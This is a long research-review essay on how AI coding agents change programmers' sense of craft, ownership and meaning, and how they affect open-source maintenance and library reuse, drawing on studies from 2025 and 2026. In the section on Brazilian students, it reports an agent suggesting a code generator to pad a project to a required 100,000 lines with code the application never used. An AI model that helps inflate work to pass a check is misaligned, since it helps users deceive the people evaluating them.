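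Engineers at both start-ups and big companies have told Adam Wespiser (2026) that the job is worse than it was a couple of years ago. He blames employers rather than the agents. He says organizations now expect "AI speed" and get it by pushing people harder, accepting only faster timelines and monitoring how much each person produces. If he is right, programmers might be happy enough using agents under a patient manager.

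The essays only partly support him. Rinaldi feels the emptiness in side projects that no manager asked for, and Griffith uses agents for both personal and professional work. It would help to look at a workplace where people do different jobs under the same pressure to use AI.

### A Danish company that graded its staff on AI

In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) studied a company they call SoftHouse. It has 1,200 employees and makes software for clients in fields such as public health and taxation, where failures can have legal or safety consequences. SoftHouse launched its AI programme in January 2025. It dropped its first tool, GitHub Copilot, after three months because engineers complained about the quality of the code, and switched to Claude Code and Claude Desktop.

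Nobody at SoftHouse had to use AI, but the company pushed it hard. Each project had an "AI ambassador", and one engineer couldn't remember a company briefing that wasn't about AI. Employees rated their own use on a five-level scale, from novice to working with agents, and managers hoped they would move up it. One engineer said the company wanted people at level 4. A test manager called the measuring "very offensive and uncomfortable" and thought fear was motivating people, since the news was full of layoffs.

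About a year after the launch, Alami and colleagues interviewed 21 people for an average of 50 minutes. They sorted what people said into five "psychological costs" and counted how many people in each job mentioned each cost.

| Cost | Engineers | Architects | Testers | Senior managers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupted craft identity (the work no longer matches who they feel they are) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
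| Lost meaning and satisfaction | 10 of 10 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Anxiety about answering for AI's work | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Heavier mental load | 7 of 10 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Distress about an uncertain future | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 |

The engineers sounded much like the essayists. One used to think of himself as an engineer who writes code, and now he "prompts an AI and then reads the code". Another had worked hard to learn keyboard shortcuts and find his way around a large program, and was sorry these skills no longer mattered much. A third said the finished product "feels like something I didn't make anymore".

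They also remained answerable for the code. One engineer had to make a phone app receive notifications and didn't know how. Claude would work it out for him, which removed the stress of the task, but he wondered whether he could stand behind the answer. "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong," he said. Another read the AI's output line by line because he was accountable for it, and felt he was working harder than before. Their position resembles the credit-blame asymmetry that Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe, since the engineers expected to be blamed if the code failed but couldn't take much credit for it.

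Testers and architects had a different experience. A test engineer liked how AI found gaps in her tests and said it complemented her work. An architect was thrilled that he could build a prototype without waiting for anyone: "I suddenly had a developer in my back pocket."

Alami and colleagues explain the pattern by "agency displacement", the extent to which AI takes over the activities through which people in a role exercise their judgment, expertise and ownership. Engineers do this largely by writing code, so an AI that writes code takes over the main part of their job. Testers do it by evaluating what others have made, and now have more to evaluate. Architects do it mostly by deciding how a system should fit together, and at SoftHouse they still made those decisions. So people who use the same tool can suffer very different losses, depending on which part of their work it replaces.

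This explanation accounts for more than Wespiser's does. If company pressure were the only cause, testers should have lost their sense of craft too, since they rated themselves on the same scale. All three testers were distressed about the future, and several had trouble finding any good use for AI in testing, so the pressure may well explain that part. But the company set its 50% adoption target specifically for engineers, so they may have felt the most pressure. Alami and colleagues think that AI causes the harms and that the company's conduct makes them worse.

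The samples are too small to establish differences between jobs. If half of the company's testers felt that AI had disrupted their craft, a random sample of three would still include none of them one time in eight. The interviewers also invited complaints by asking about concerns and following up with "How did that make you feel?" The director of the AI programme recruited the participants and knew who they were, which may have made some of them more guarded.

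The ten engineers used AI to different degrees. Three ran automated workflows with agents. Three others used AI for routine help and still wrote most of their code themselves, and one could do little more than experiment because of clients' rules. If the harm depends on how much AI has taken over, the engineers who still wrote most of their code should have lost less. Perhaps they did, and the count doesn't show it because it gives the same weight to a passing remark and an hour of grief. But some of the distress may also come from watching what is happening to colleagues and expecting the same. The head of one of the company's business units mentioned a developer who hadn't written a line of code in a month.

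The ten also included a junior engineer with two years' experience. His inclusion is slight evidence that some newcomers feel a loss, although newcomers in Mali and colleagues' survey hardly reported one.

Job titles are probably only a rough guide to what matters. The architect with a developer in his back pocket also said that AI was taking away "all the fun parts" and that he was now "just a prompt monkey". He missed being able to check things in the code himself. Alami and colleagues accept that roles are a rough guide, and suggest that what people lose depends more on their relationships with particular activities. This idea also fits the essays better than the contrast between process and result does. Griffith's central activity was holding an exact model of the machine in his head, which the agent took over, while Thomas's was planning, which he kept. But without an independent way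 to find out which activity is central to a person, the idea will be as easy to defend against contrary evidence as the explanation it replaces. Alami and colleagues propose that researchers develop such a method. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (Melegati, 2026) also calls for research on how engineers' roles shape the way they adjust their sense of who they are.

People at SoftHouse found ways to cope. The engineer who now prompts and reads starts each day by coding by hand, because "if you don't use it, you lose it". The junior engineer limits how much he delegates. Others told themselves that their job had always been to deliver software, not code. These responses did more to preserve people's skills than their sense of identity, and some people had accepted the loss. Asked how he dealt with the heavier mental load, the engineer with the morning routine said,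 "I don't. I just keep going." His routine also depends on some control over his own day, which many employees don't have, as the discussion of alienation noted.

### Progress without absorption

Other interviewers have heard similar things outside this company. Russo (2026), in *Out of Place in My Own Work*, talked to 21 software engineers in different roles and organizations. He describes a growing number of engineers who work faster but feel less like engineers, and calls their condition "AI-induced displacement". It has six dimensions:

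- how engineers justify adopting a solution that an AI produced
- how their professional identity shifts
- conflicts with ethical and professional standards
- interruptions to focus and flow
- changes in how teams collaborate and recognize each other's work
- the loss of meaning, and doubts about whether they can keep doing the job in the long run

Alami and colleagues describe AI as displacing an activity, while Russo sees it displacing the engineer, who no longer feels at home in the profession. Russo's list of the dimensions of this displacement includes relations with colleagues, which the essayists hardly mention. An engineer used to earn respect for a clever fix, and it isn't obvious what her teammates should admire when an agent finds it. The list is useful for deciding what to ask people, but it doesn't show how many engineers experience each dimension or how badly.

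Appiah's (2026) master's thesis, *Developer Productivity in the Age of Generative AI*, gives a happier but still mixed picture, based on interviews with 12 senior engineers in mid-2025. They described moving from "coder to conductor", with more of their attention on strategy and less on implementation. They felt more autonomous but worried about losing their skills, as in Malouf's failed coding test.

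Feeling autonomous and feeling competent usually go together in skilled work, but AI can raise one feeling and threaten the other. Starr, Mann and Storey (2026) offer distinctions that help explain this in *Theory of Developer Momentum*. They interviewed 12 professional developers in depth, all from an earlier group of 27, then held eight more interviews to check whether the theory matched interviewees' experience and how it applied to work with agents. The developers described their work as movement, such as going uphill, hitting a wall and getting over the hump.

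Starr and colleagues use "momentum" to mean the experience of making progress towards the goal of a task. It differs from flow and from motivation, which they say comes from caring about the work. Flow explains how someone can be immersed for an afternoon, but not how she gets started or returns to a hard task the next morning.

A programmer could therefore gain momentum and lose flow at the same time. An agent got Thomas's diagram tool moving after years at a standstill, and agents build Rinaldi's ideas. Neither requires the absorption that Griffith and Orosz remember. Agents would then please people who mainly valued making progress, but not those who mainly valued being absorbed. This is a guess about the essayists, because the theory comes from developers' accounts of their own work. Starr and colleagues present it as a way of looking at AI-assisted work, not as a measurement of AI's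 effects.

They also point out that writing code and coming to understand it are "no longer naturally coupled", so a programmer who generates code has to make a separate effort to understand it. They cite a lab study by Vaithilingam and colleagues in which 24 people did programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. All 12 who tried to repair the generated code found this harder than repairing their own, and three couldn't finish. That early version of Copilot would have made more mistakes than today's agents. But Naur would have predicted the difficulty, since the people doing the repairs had no theory of the code.

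### Programmers who enjoy working with agents

Some experienced developers do set out to understand what the agent writes, and say they enjoy the work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* observed 13 of them for 45 minutes each as they used agents on their own tasks, and surveyed another 99. The survey asked how much people enjoyed developing software with agents compared with doing it without them, on a scale from 1 (extremely displeased) to 6 (extremely pleased). The average was 5.11.

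These developers closely controlled the agent. Nine of the 13 were working in fields they knew and reviewed every change it made. Three were working in unfamiliar fields and didn't always read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and stopped it from doing things like installing packages they didn't want. The last wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing program. Two developers had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Across the group, a typical prompt had the agent carry out about two steps. The developers disliked losing control even briefly. One complained that the agent kept changing things "without me actually understanding what's going on".

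The researchers emailed people who contributed to or followed AI projects on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and only 6% replied. They admit that this was a good way to find skilled users but a poorer way to measure feelings. The 13 people they watched are a better test. The researchers looked for people who had started using AI tools because of requirements at work, and all 13 were positive too. That also counts somewhat against Wespiser's explanation. But most of the 13 were contacts of the researchers or their acquaintances, and people are unlikely to complain much to someone who is paying them $100 to demonstrate a tool.

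The contrast with SoftHouse is smaller than it looks. Its engineers also reviewed code line by line, and Alami and colleagues found little opposition to AI among them. The survey asked for an overall rating of enjoyment, while Alami and colleagues counted anyone who described a loss. Griffith, who finds agents miraculous but misses the click, might have given a 5 in the survey and would certainly have been counted among the ten engineers.

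One of the 99, who had more than 25 years' experience and was on disability, said that agents had made it possible to code again. For people in that position, unlike for Griffith, the alternative to working with agents is being unable to work.

Others enjoy giving up control. *Good Vibrations?* (Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2025) draws on 46 Reddit discussions and 88 LinkedIn posts about vibe coding, and on interviews with 11 people who had tried it. Flow and joy came up in all three sources. One interviewee with 46 years' programming experience said that vibe coding "brings back the joy of programming". Psychologists think flow requires clear goals, a challenge that matches the person's skill, and quick feedback. Vibe coders get frequent feedback because they work with the AI in short exchanges and see the program change after each one.

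One interviewee described the attraction as "ceding a lot of decision-making authority to the agent", which was "sort of intoxicating" because programmers normally have to decide about everything. The careful developers also reported having fun, but what they enjoyed was nearly the opposite. Enjoyment is therefore a poor guide to agency, since a vibe coder may enjoy herself because she is making fewer of the choices.

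Pimenova and colleagues chose not to count how often people said each thing. Many of the posts came from a forum for vibe coding enthusiasts, and people on LinkedIn post under their real names, often with their careers in mind. The posts also date from May 2025, when the term was three months old and the practice still felt new. Even then, some people complained about waiting for slow responses, and one said that being in "constant code review mode" was more exhausting than their work had been before. Agents can now work alone for much longer, so vibe coders may get less of the quick feedback that flow depends on.

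### Students who claimed the ideas but not the code

Interviews and essays give only the programmer's own account. A university course in Brazil let researchers compare what students said about their programs with a record of how they made them. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) covers 18 pairs of students, most of them close to graduating, in an elective on building software with AI agents. Each pair had one week to build and publish an application of at least 100,000 lines. They had to write a dated specification for each part before the code, save every prompt, and label every change with the agent that made it. Afterwards, 33 of the 36 students answered a questionnaire.

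The median student claimed 50% of the project's ideas and 20% of its code, and five students claimed none of the code. Only 27% agreed that the code was truly theirs, and 48% disagreed. Bergh and Vassar's students, who used a chat window for much smaller tasks, had called 45% of their code their own. The drop to 20% is about what one would expect when an agent does more of the work.

One student compared themselves to the engineer on a building site and the AI to the bricklayer. Another thought that authorship belonged to whoever had the idea, "even if it executes the code". A third would feel the code was theirs only if they had written all of it. The students reached these positions after a week with an agent, and they are roughly the ones that Hall and Chiang argue over.

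Students who design a system in detail have a good claim to be its architects even if an agent builds it, but the project files cast doubt on whether many of these students had done that. Agents wrote at least 69% of the 277 specifications. The students marked only three as handwritten and did not declare the origin of the rest. One pair got a specification by typing "you can write the spec". The median prompt was 15 words, and 13% of prompts had three words or fewer, such as "continue". One student claimed credit for 70% of the ideas because they had guided the AI, but they had read none of the code, and an agent had submitted every specification in that project.

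The students may still have had the ideas, since they could have worked them out in conversation with each other and the saved prompts cover only about half of the agents' work. But the tool library's volunteer decided that each drill needed its own entry only because she had to write the code. If an agent writes both the specification and the code, a person can have a general idea for a hairdressers' booking system and never face that kind of question.

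Most students didn't know their programs well. Of the 33, 58% said they couldn't explain any part of the code to a colleague, and 55% said they couldn't change it without the agent. About half felt responsible for its defects, including six who couldn't have fixed them on their own. The median student had read 30% of the generated code. The assignment made it hard to read much more, since reading 100,000 lines at 500 lines an hour would take 200 hours, and the median student spent eight hours on the whole project.

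Students who had read more of the code felt more ownership of it. The correlation was 0.43, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both measures rank the students in the same order. They also said they knew the code better, with a correlation of 0.35. Both findings fit Pierce, Kostova and Dirks's theory that people come to feel something is theirs partly by getting to know it. But ownership correlated more strongly with students' confidence in their programming, at 0.57. Confident programmers may find code easier to read and also be quicker to call it theirs, in which case making the others read more would help less than the figures suggest. Pinto and colleagues calculated 36 such correlations without correcting for the number, and 16 looked significant, compared with about two expected by chance alone.

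Comparing partners avoids some of these problems, because both worked on the same program. In 10 of the 14 pairs where the comparison was possible, the student who had submitted more of the changes felt more ownership of the code. But that student didn't know the code any better. Directing the agent seems to have made students feel that the program was theirs without giving them the understanding that would help justify that feeling.

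Among the 15 students whose own changes could be checked, the share of the code they said they had written also had almost no correlation (0.02) with the share of changes they had marked, while working, as at least partly handwritten. Eleven had never marked a change that way, yet their median claim was that they had written 20% of the code. They may have counted their ideas as code or forgotten to label their edits. Either way, programmers' estimates of how much code they wrote themselves, including those in JetBrains' surveys, deserve some caution.

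The project records weren't always accurate either. Only three pairs reached 100,000 lines, and all three did it with generated code that their application never used. One pair asked its agent how to reach 100,000 lines, and the agent suggested a program that would generate the code. The pair ended up with 137,733 lines, of which 742 did anything. Another pair's agent warned that padding would be "artificial inflation", but the pair padded the project anyway, then replaced its history with a new one containing backdated specifications, three of them from before the project existed. The researchers caught this because GitHub keeps its own log of such changes.

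Pinto and colleagues conclude that teachers should grade what agents don't supply automatically. They suggest having students write the first draft of each specification and holding short oral checks in which a student finds a feature in the code or explains a decision. Naur would have approved of the oral checks, since an examiner can find out in five minutes whether a student can explain a program and justify its design.

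## Reuse and variety in public code

Brooks counted being useful to other people among the joys of programming. Programmers can be useful to people they never meet by publishing code for others to build on. A library is a package of ready-made code, and its maintainers are the people who look after it. Many libraries are open source.

### What a library offers

The tracker needs today's date to apply its rule for late tools. Suppose the tool library is in Seattle and its website runs on a computer set to Universal Time, as many do. Seattle is seven hours behind in summer, so at 5 p.m. on Saturday the computer's date changes to Sunday, and every tool due Saturday turns red. An agent could fix this with a short function that subtracts seven hours, but in winter, when Seattle is eight hours behind, the tools would turn red at 11 p.m., an hour early.

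A date-handling library already covers this, because programmers in other cities ran into the problem years ago and reported it. When a government changes the dates when clocks move, the maintainers correct the library once and every program that installs the new version is fixed, while the agent's function stays wrong until the volunteer notices.

Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, argues that people valued being able to read the code before trusting it and to fix it, the community around it, a hosted version they didn't have to run themselves, and makers who had spent a good part of their lives on the problem. In Bleasel's view, the code itself was never what made open source valuable, since anyone could always copy it.

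Makers also gain when others reuse their code. If the volunteer published her lending rules, a tool library in another town might use them, find a case she had missed, and send back a correction. She would have readers, a better tracker and some standing among people who do similar work. On Hurka's view, her achievement would also be better in itself, because it would do more good. She would get none of this just from having a tracker that works, so reuse is part of the value of making software as well as of having it.

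Reuse also has risks. The volunteer probably hasn't read the code in the libraries she installs, and their maintainers may abandon them or publish versions that break her tracker.

### Functions that nobody looks after

Ben Werdmuller, a technology blogger, writes in *A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft* that AI seems to replace libraries more than it replaces a program's main code. Programmers who needed a function used to look for a library that had it. Now they can ask an AI to write one, and it will probably fit their program better. But people maintain and upgrade libraries, and Werdmuller doubts that AI does the same for the functions it writes. If a thousand trackers each contain their own date function, someone who finds the winter fault in one can't fix the others.

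An agent could fix each copy when its owner asks, but somebody has to notice the fault first. The volunteer hears about faults only from her own members, while maintainers hear from all their users.

Agents still use libraries, though. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests written by coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept ("merge") or reject. In 29.5% of them, the new code imported at least one library, and together the agents used 3,988 different outside packages. Only 1.3% added a library that the project didn't already use, so agents working in an existing project mostly build with what is already there. These figures can't show whether agents reuse too little, because nobody has established how often a good programmer would import or add a library.

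Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for duplication directly in *More Code, Less Reuse*. They compared every new function in 617 pull requests to one Python project with every function the project already had. They scored each pull request by its closest match, so a high score suggests the author rewrote something that existed. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287 and people's 0.153. These averages are low probably because many pull requests added no functions and scored zero, so part of the gap may come from agents adding functions more often. Reviewers didn't seem to mind the duplication. In a larger set of 3,858 pull requests, their comments on agents' work were less angry than their comments on people's.

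More capable models may reuse more code. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), researchers told eight models to solve tasks using a library. The models never opened it in 24% of the trials, but the more capable ones used it more. When the researchers let GPT-5.6 Luna reason for longer, it read 15 of the library's files instead of 2 and passed 84.5% of the tests instead of 51.4%.

How much it matters if an agent writes its own version of a library depends on the library. A volunteer loses little if her agent writes its own function for capitalizing members' names. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark in which agents rebuilt Python libraries without human help. Their versions passed about 80% of the tests for simple libraries, under 20% for moderately complex ones, and almost none for cryptography and networking. Agents have improved a great deal since,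 but the order of difficulty is probably still the same.

Agents might also steer people towards libraries that are already popular. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that language models favour well-established ones. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) compared pairs of libraries that do similar jobs, and in 11% of pairs, six models wrote noticeably better code with one library than with the other. If a programmer publishes a better date library next year, agents may therefore keep recommending the old one.

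### A model of unread libraries

Koren and three fellow economists worry about something different. In the model that Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, set out, people go on using libraries, but through an agent, so they never read the documentation or report a bug. The economists call this vibe coding, although it also covers someone who reads all of the agent's code but never visits the library's website. The model works as follows:

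1. A developer pays to write a package before knowing how good it will be. A few packages turn out far better than the rest.
2. She then decides whether to share it. Sharing costs her something in packaging, documentation and upkeep. Her reward, such as reputation, job offers or customers, grows with the number of users, so she shares only a package good enough to attract plenty of them.
3. Each user picks a package and uses it either directly or through AI. If AI makes a package *z* times as useful, a share *z*³ / (1 + *z*³) of users choose AI. That is half of them when *z* is 1 and about 70% when *z* is 1.33.
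4. The option of using AI raises the value of every package. If 70% of users choose it, packages become (1 − 0.7)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.49 times as useful on average. Since developers build new packages out of old ones, writing a package also becomes about 12% cheaper.
5. Only people who use a package directly reward its maintainer, so the average reward per user falls by 70%.

The 12% saving can't make up for the 70% loss. The table shows what the model implies at 70% AI use, with the values Koren and colleagues prefer for its other quantities. They don't calculate the last column, but it follows from their formulas.

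| Change from a world without AI | Only developers use AI, and users still deal with libraries directly | 70% of users go through AI | 70% of users go through AI, and sharing also costs 70% less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packages written | +16% | −74% | −70% |
| Packages shared | no change | −70% | no change |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% | −33% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% | no change |

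The first column describes the short run and the second the long run. In the second, users get less out of software even though AI has made each package more useful, because they have far fewer packages to choose from:

0.95 (quality) × 1.49 (usefulness) × 0.45 (variety) ≈ 0.64

The predicted collapse depends on step 5. If people who use packages through AI also rewarded maintainers, the model would no longer predict a collapse, but these users would have to bring in at least 84% as much as direct users for developers to keep writing as many packages as before. Koren and colleagues therefore suggest that AI companies share subscription income with maintainers according to how much agents use each library, much as Spotify pays musicians.

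Some maintainers don't depend on direct users. Companies pay employees to work on open-source code, and some of the motives von Krogh and colleagues catalogued don't need an audience. The model also has a fixed number of users. If AI tripled the number of people building on a library while the share who used it directly fell to a third of its earlier level, the maintainer would have as many direct users as before.

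The cost of sharing may matter most. Koren and colleagues hold it constant, but agents can write documentation and do much of the upkeep, which could lower it. If it fell as far as the reward did, as in the last column, developers would share as many packages as before. The packages would be worse on average, because weaker ones would become worth sharing, and users would be about as well off as they were.

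### Fewer readers, more packages

The best example of step 5 is Tailwind CSS, a library for styling web pages. Koren and colleagues report that downloads have risen steadily while people ask fewer public questions about it. Tailwind's creator says documentation traffic is down about 40% since early 2023 and revenue is down close to 80%. Tailwind also sells ready-made page components, which an agent can write, so some of the lost revenue may be unrelated to the drop in documentation traffic.

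Programmers also share knowledge by answering questions in public. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that the number of questions asked each month on Stack Overflow fell from about 113,000 in 2022 to 986 in September 2026. The number had already fallen by more than a third between 2017 and 2022. But a study that Koren and colleagues cite estimates that ChatGPT cut activity by about 25% within six months, compared with similar sites where people had limited access to it.

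People are reading and asking less, but they haven't begun to publish less. Malo and colleagues counted new packages on registries, the online catalogues from which programmers install libraries. On the main Python registry, the number of new packages grew by 26% a year before ChatGPT, 1% a year from then until January 2025, and 23% a year after coding agents arrived. On the Rust registry, growth over the same periods went from 39% to 19% and then to 123%. Growth also sped up when they counted only packages whose authors later published a second version, which removes some of the junk.

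These trends can't show that agents caused the growth, and a few strong years don't refute a long-run prediction. The growth counts against the model's short-run prediction that the number of shared packages stays the same, and it would make sense if sharing had become easier. It is less clear whether anyone will maintain the new packages. In a small sample of open-source alternatives to commercial products, projects that predate ChatGPT had a median of 167 contributors and newer ones had 4, although the older projects have had longer to attract people.

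AI-written projects can attract many outside participants. The Craft suite, twelve applications meant to replace programs such as Photoshop and Excel, grew to 2.6 million lines of code in twelve days, and at least 61% of its changes credited an AI. In that time, 2,075 outsiders reported problems or made requests, and 876 proposed changes of their own. According to the suite's own plans, a typical application is half ready for real work.

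### Contributions from strangers

Open-source projects recruit maintainers from people who first contribute a small fix. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, 2026) studied more than two million pull requests and issues (reports of problems) in 294 widely used projects. They used earlier data to estimate what 2025 would have looked like if nothing had changed. Pull requests increased, and maintainers accepted a smaller share of them. Among people who contributed only once, the acceptance rate was 18% lower than the estimate. This method can't separate the effect of AI from other changes that year, and some maintainers also blame a poor job market, which leads people to collect contributions for their résumés.

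The cURL project, which makes a tool for transferring data, used to pay people who found security flaws. It ended the scheme in January 2026, after AI-written reports had cut the valid share from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. In a Linux Foundation survey described in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern. Other projects have responded by setting rules. Linux requires a person to sign off on AI-assisted code, and the terminal program Ghostty requires contributors to disclose AI use and understand what they submit.

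Agents also help maintainers. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) describes a 15-year-old WordPress plugin that he had nearly stopped working on and that a stranger kept going. Catching up on the chores had become harder than ignoring them, until agents took them over. He advises maintainers to "read every diff, and keep the decisions for yourself". This is one enthusiast's account. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, found a more limited benefit when they compared open-source projects that adopted agents with similar ones that didn't. Agents sped up work considerably at first, but only in projects with no earlier sign of AI tools. In the other projects, the gains were small or brief.

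In a Linux Foundation study that Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026) links to, 72% of companies that sell services around open-source code reported that AI had helped them on balance. But these companies can earn money without anyone reading their documentation, so under the model they are the least worrying case.

### Seventy-three websites

Public software could also become less varied even if people published more of it. Sarkar's idea of "mechanised convergence" predicts this. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho looked for it in *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of a University of Washington course. Seventy-three graduate students each built a promotional website for a different real business. The course strongly recommended Lovable, a vibe-coding platform, and the marking scheme rewarded original designs that avoided a generic AI look.

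Boussioux and colleagues used an image-recognition model to turn each homepage into a list of numbers, then scored all 2,628 pairs for similarity, with 100 for identical pages. The average pair scored 23, and the median score between a site and its closest match was 49. Two IT consultancy sites by different students scored 86. A grouping program sorted 64 of the 73 sites into six styles, but with other settings it found between three and twelve.

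They also calculated an effective number of designs, which would be 73 if the sites had nothing in common and 1 if they were identical. It came to 12. Even slight resemblance lowers this number sharply. If every pair of sites scored exactly 23, the formula would give about 15 designs. Much of the drop from 73 to 12 therefore reflects a mild general likeness, which small-business homepages may have no matter how they are made.

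Boussioux and colleagues had no websites made without AI for comparison. They cite earlier research finding that websites grew more alike after 2007, partly because designers shared libraries and frameworks. So reuse itself reduces variety, and people who want programmers to build on each other's work have to accept some sameness. Sameness can also be useful, since someone who has seen one restaurant's website knows where to find the opening hours on the next. In 65 feedback sessions with business owners and customers, nobody asked for a site to look less like other sites.

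On average, the 58 students who answered a survey put their share of control, relative to the AI's, at 67 out of 100 and rated the quality of their sites 6.1 out of 7. Neither rating was related to how unusual a student's site was (correlations of 0.06 and 0.13), although a sample this size can't rule out a weak link. In recordings of nine students at work, only 15 of 440 spoken judgements about the AI's output mentioned originality. The students felt in charge, but none of them could see the other sites well enough to know how common their own design was, which Boussioux and colleagues call "authored ignorance".

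The paper's subtitle refers to trading collective diversity for individual creativity, but the survey had no question about whether students felt more creative than they would have without AI. The claim about individual creativity is based on earlier work, including an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers who received ideas from AI wrote better stories that were more similar to each other.

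### Who bears the loss

Harm to the shared stock of code often occurs without harm to the people who make it, and vice versa. Tailwind is more popular than ever, but its creator has lost most of his income. The volunteer whose agent writes a date function loses nothing she had, but the maintainers of an existing library don't get the bug report she might have sent. A hobbyist who codes by hand and never publishes gets all the satisfaction of the work but adds nothing to the shared stock.

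Some maintainers have lost a part of the work that doesn't show up in the code. Afroz and colleagues quote mentors who used to enjoy reviewing a newcomer's first attempt because they could see from the mistakes what the person had misunderstood. One asked, "And now am I supposed to bond with Claude or Gemini?" The changes this mentor accepts may be at least as good as those a beginner would have written alone.

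The two kinds of harm combine when a project has nobody to take it over. In *What We're No Longer Seeing*, Averick (2026) writes for the maintainers of stdlib, a JavaScript library for scientific computing, who interviewed more than a hundred people in and around their community. She argues that maintainers used to notice newcomers when they got stuck and asked for help, and that newcomers now resolve those difficulties with AI before anyone sees them. The newcomers may be learning just as much, but a maintainer can't encourage someone she doesn't know exists, or ask her to take over the project. Paying maintainers for what agents use, as Koren and colleagues propose, would replace lost income but wouldn't help them find a successor.
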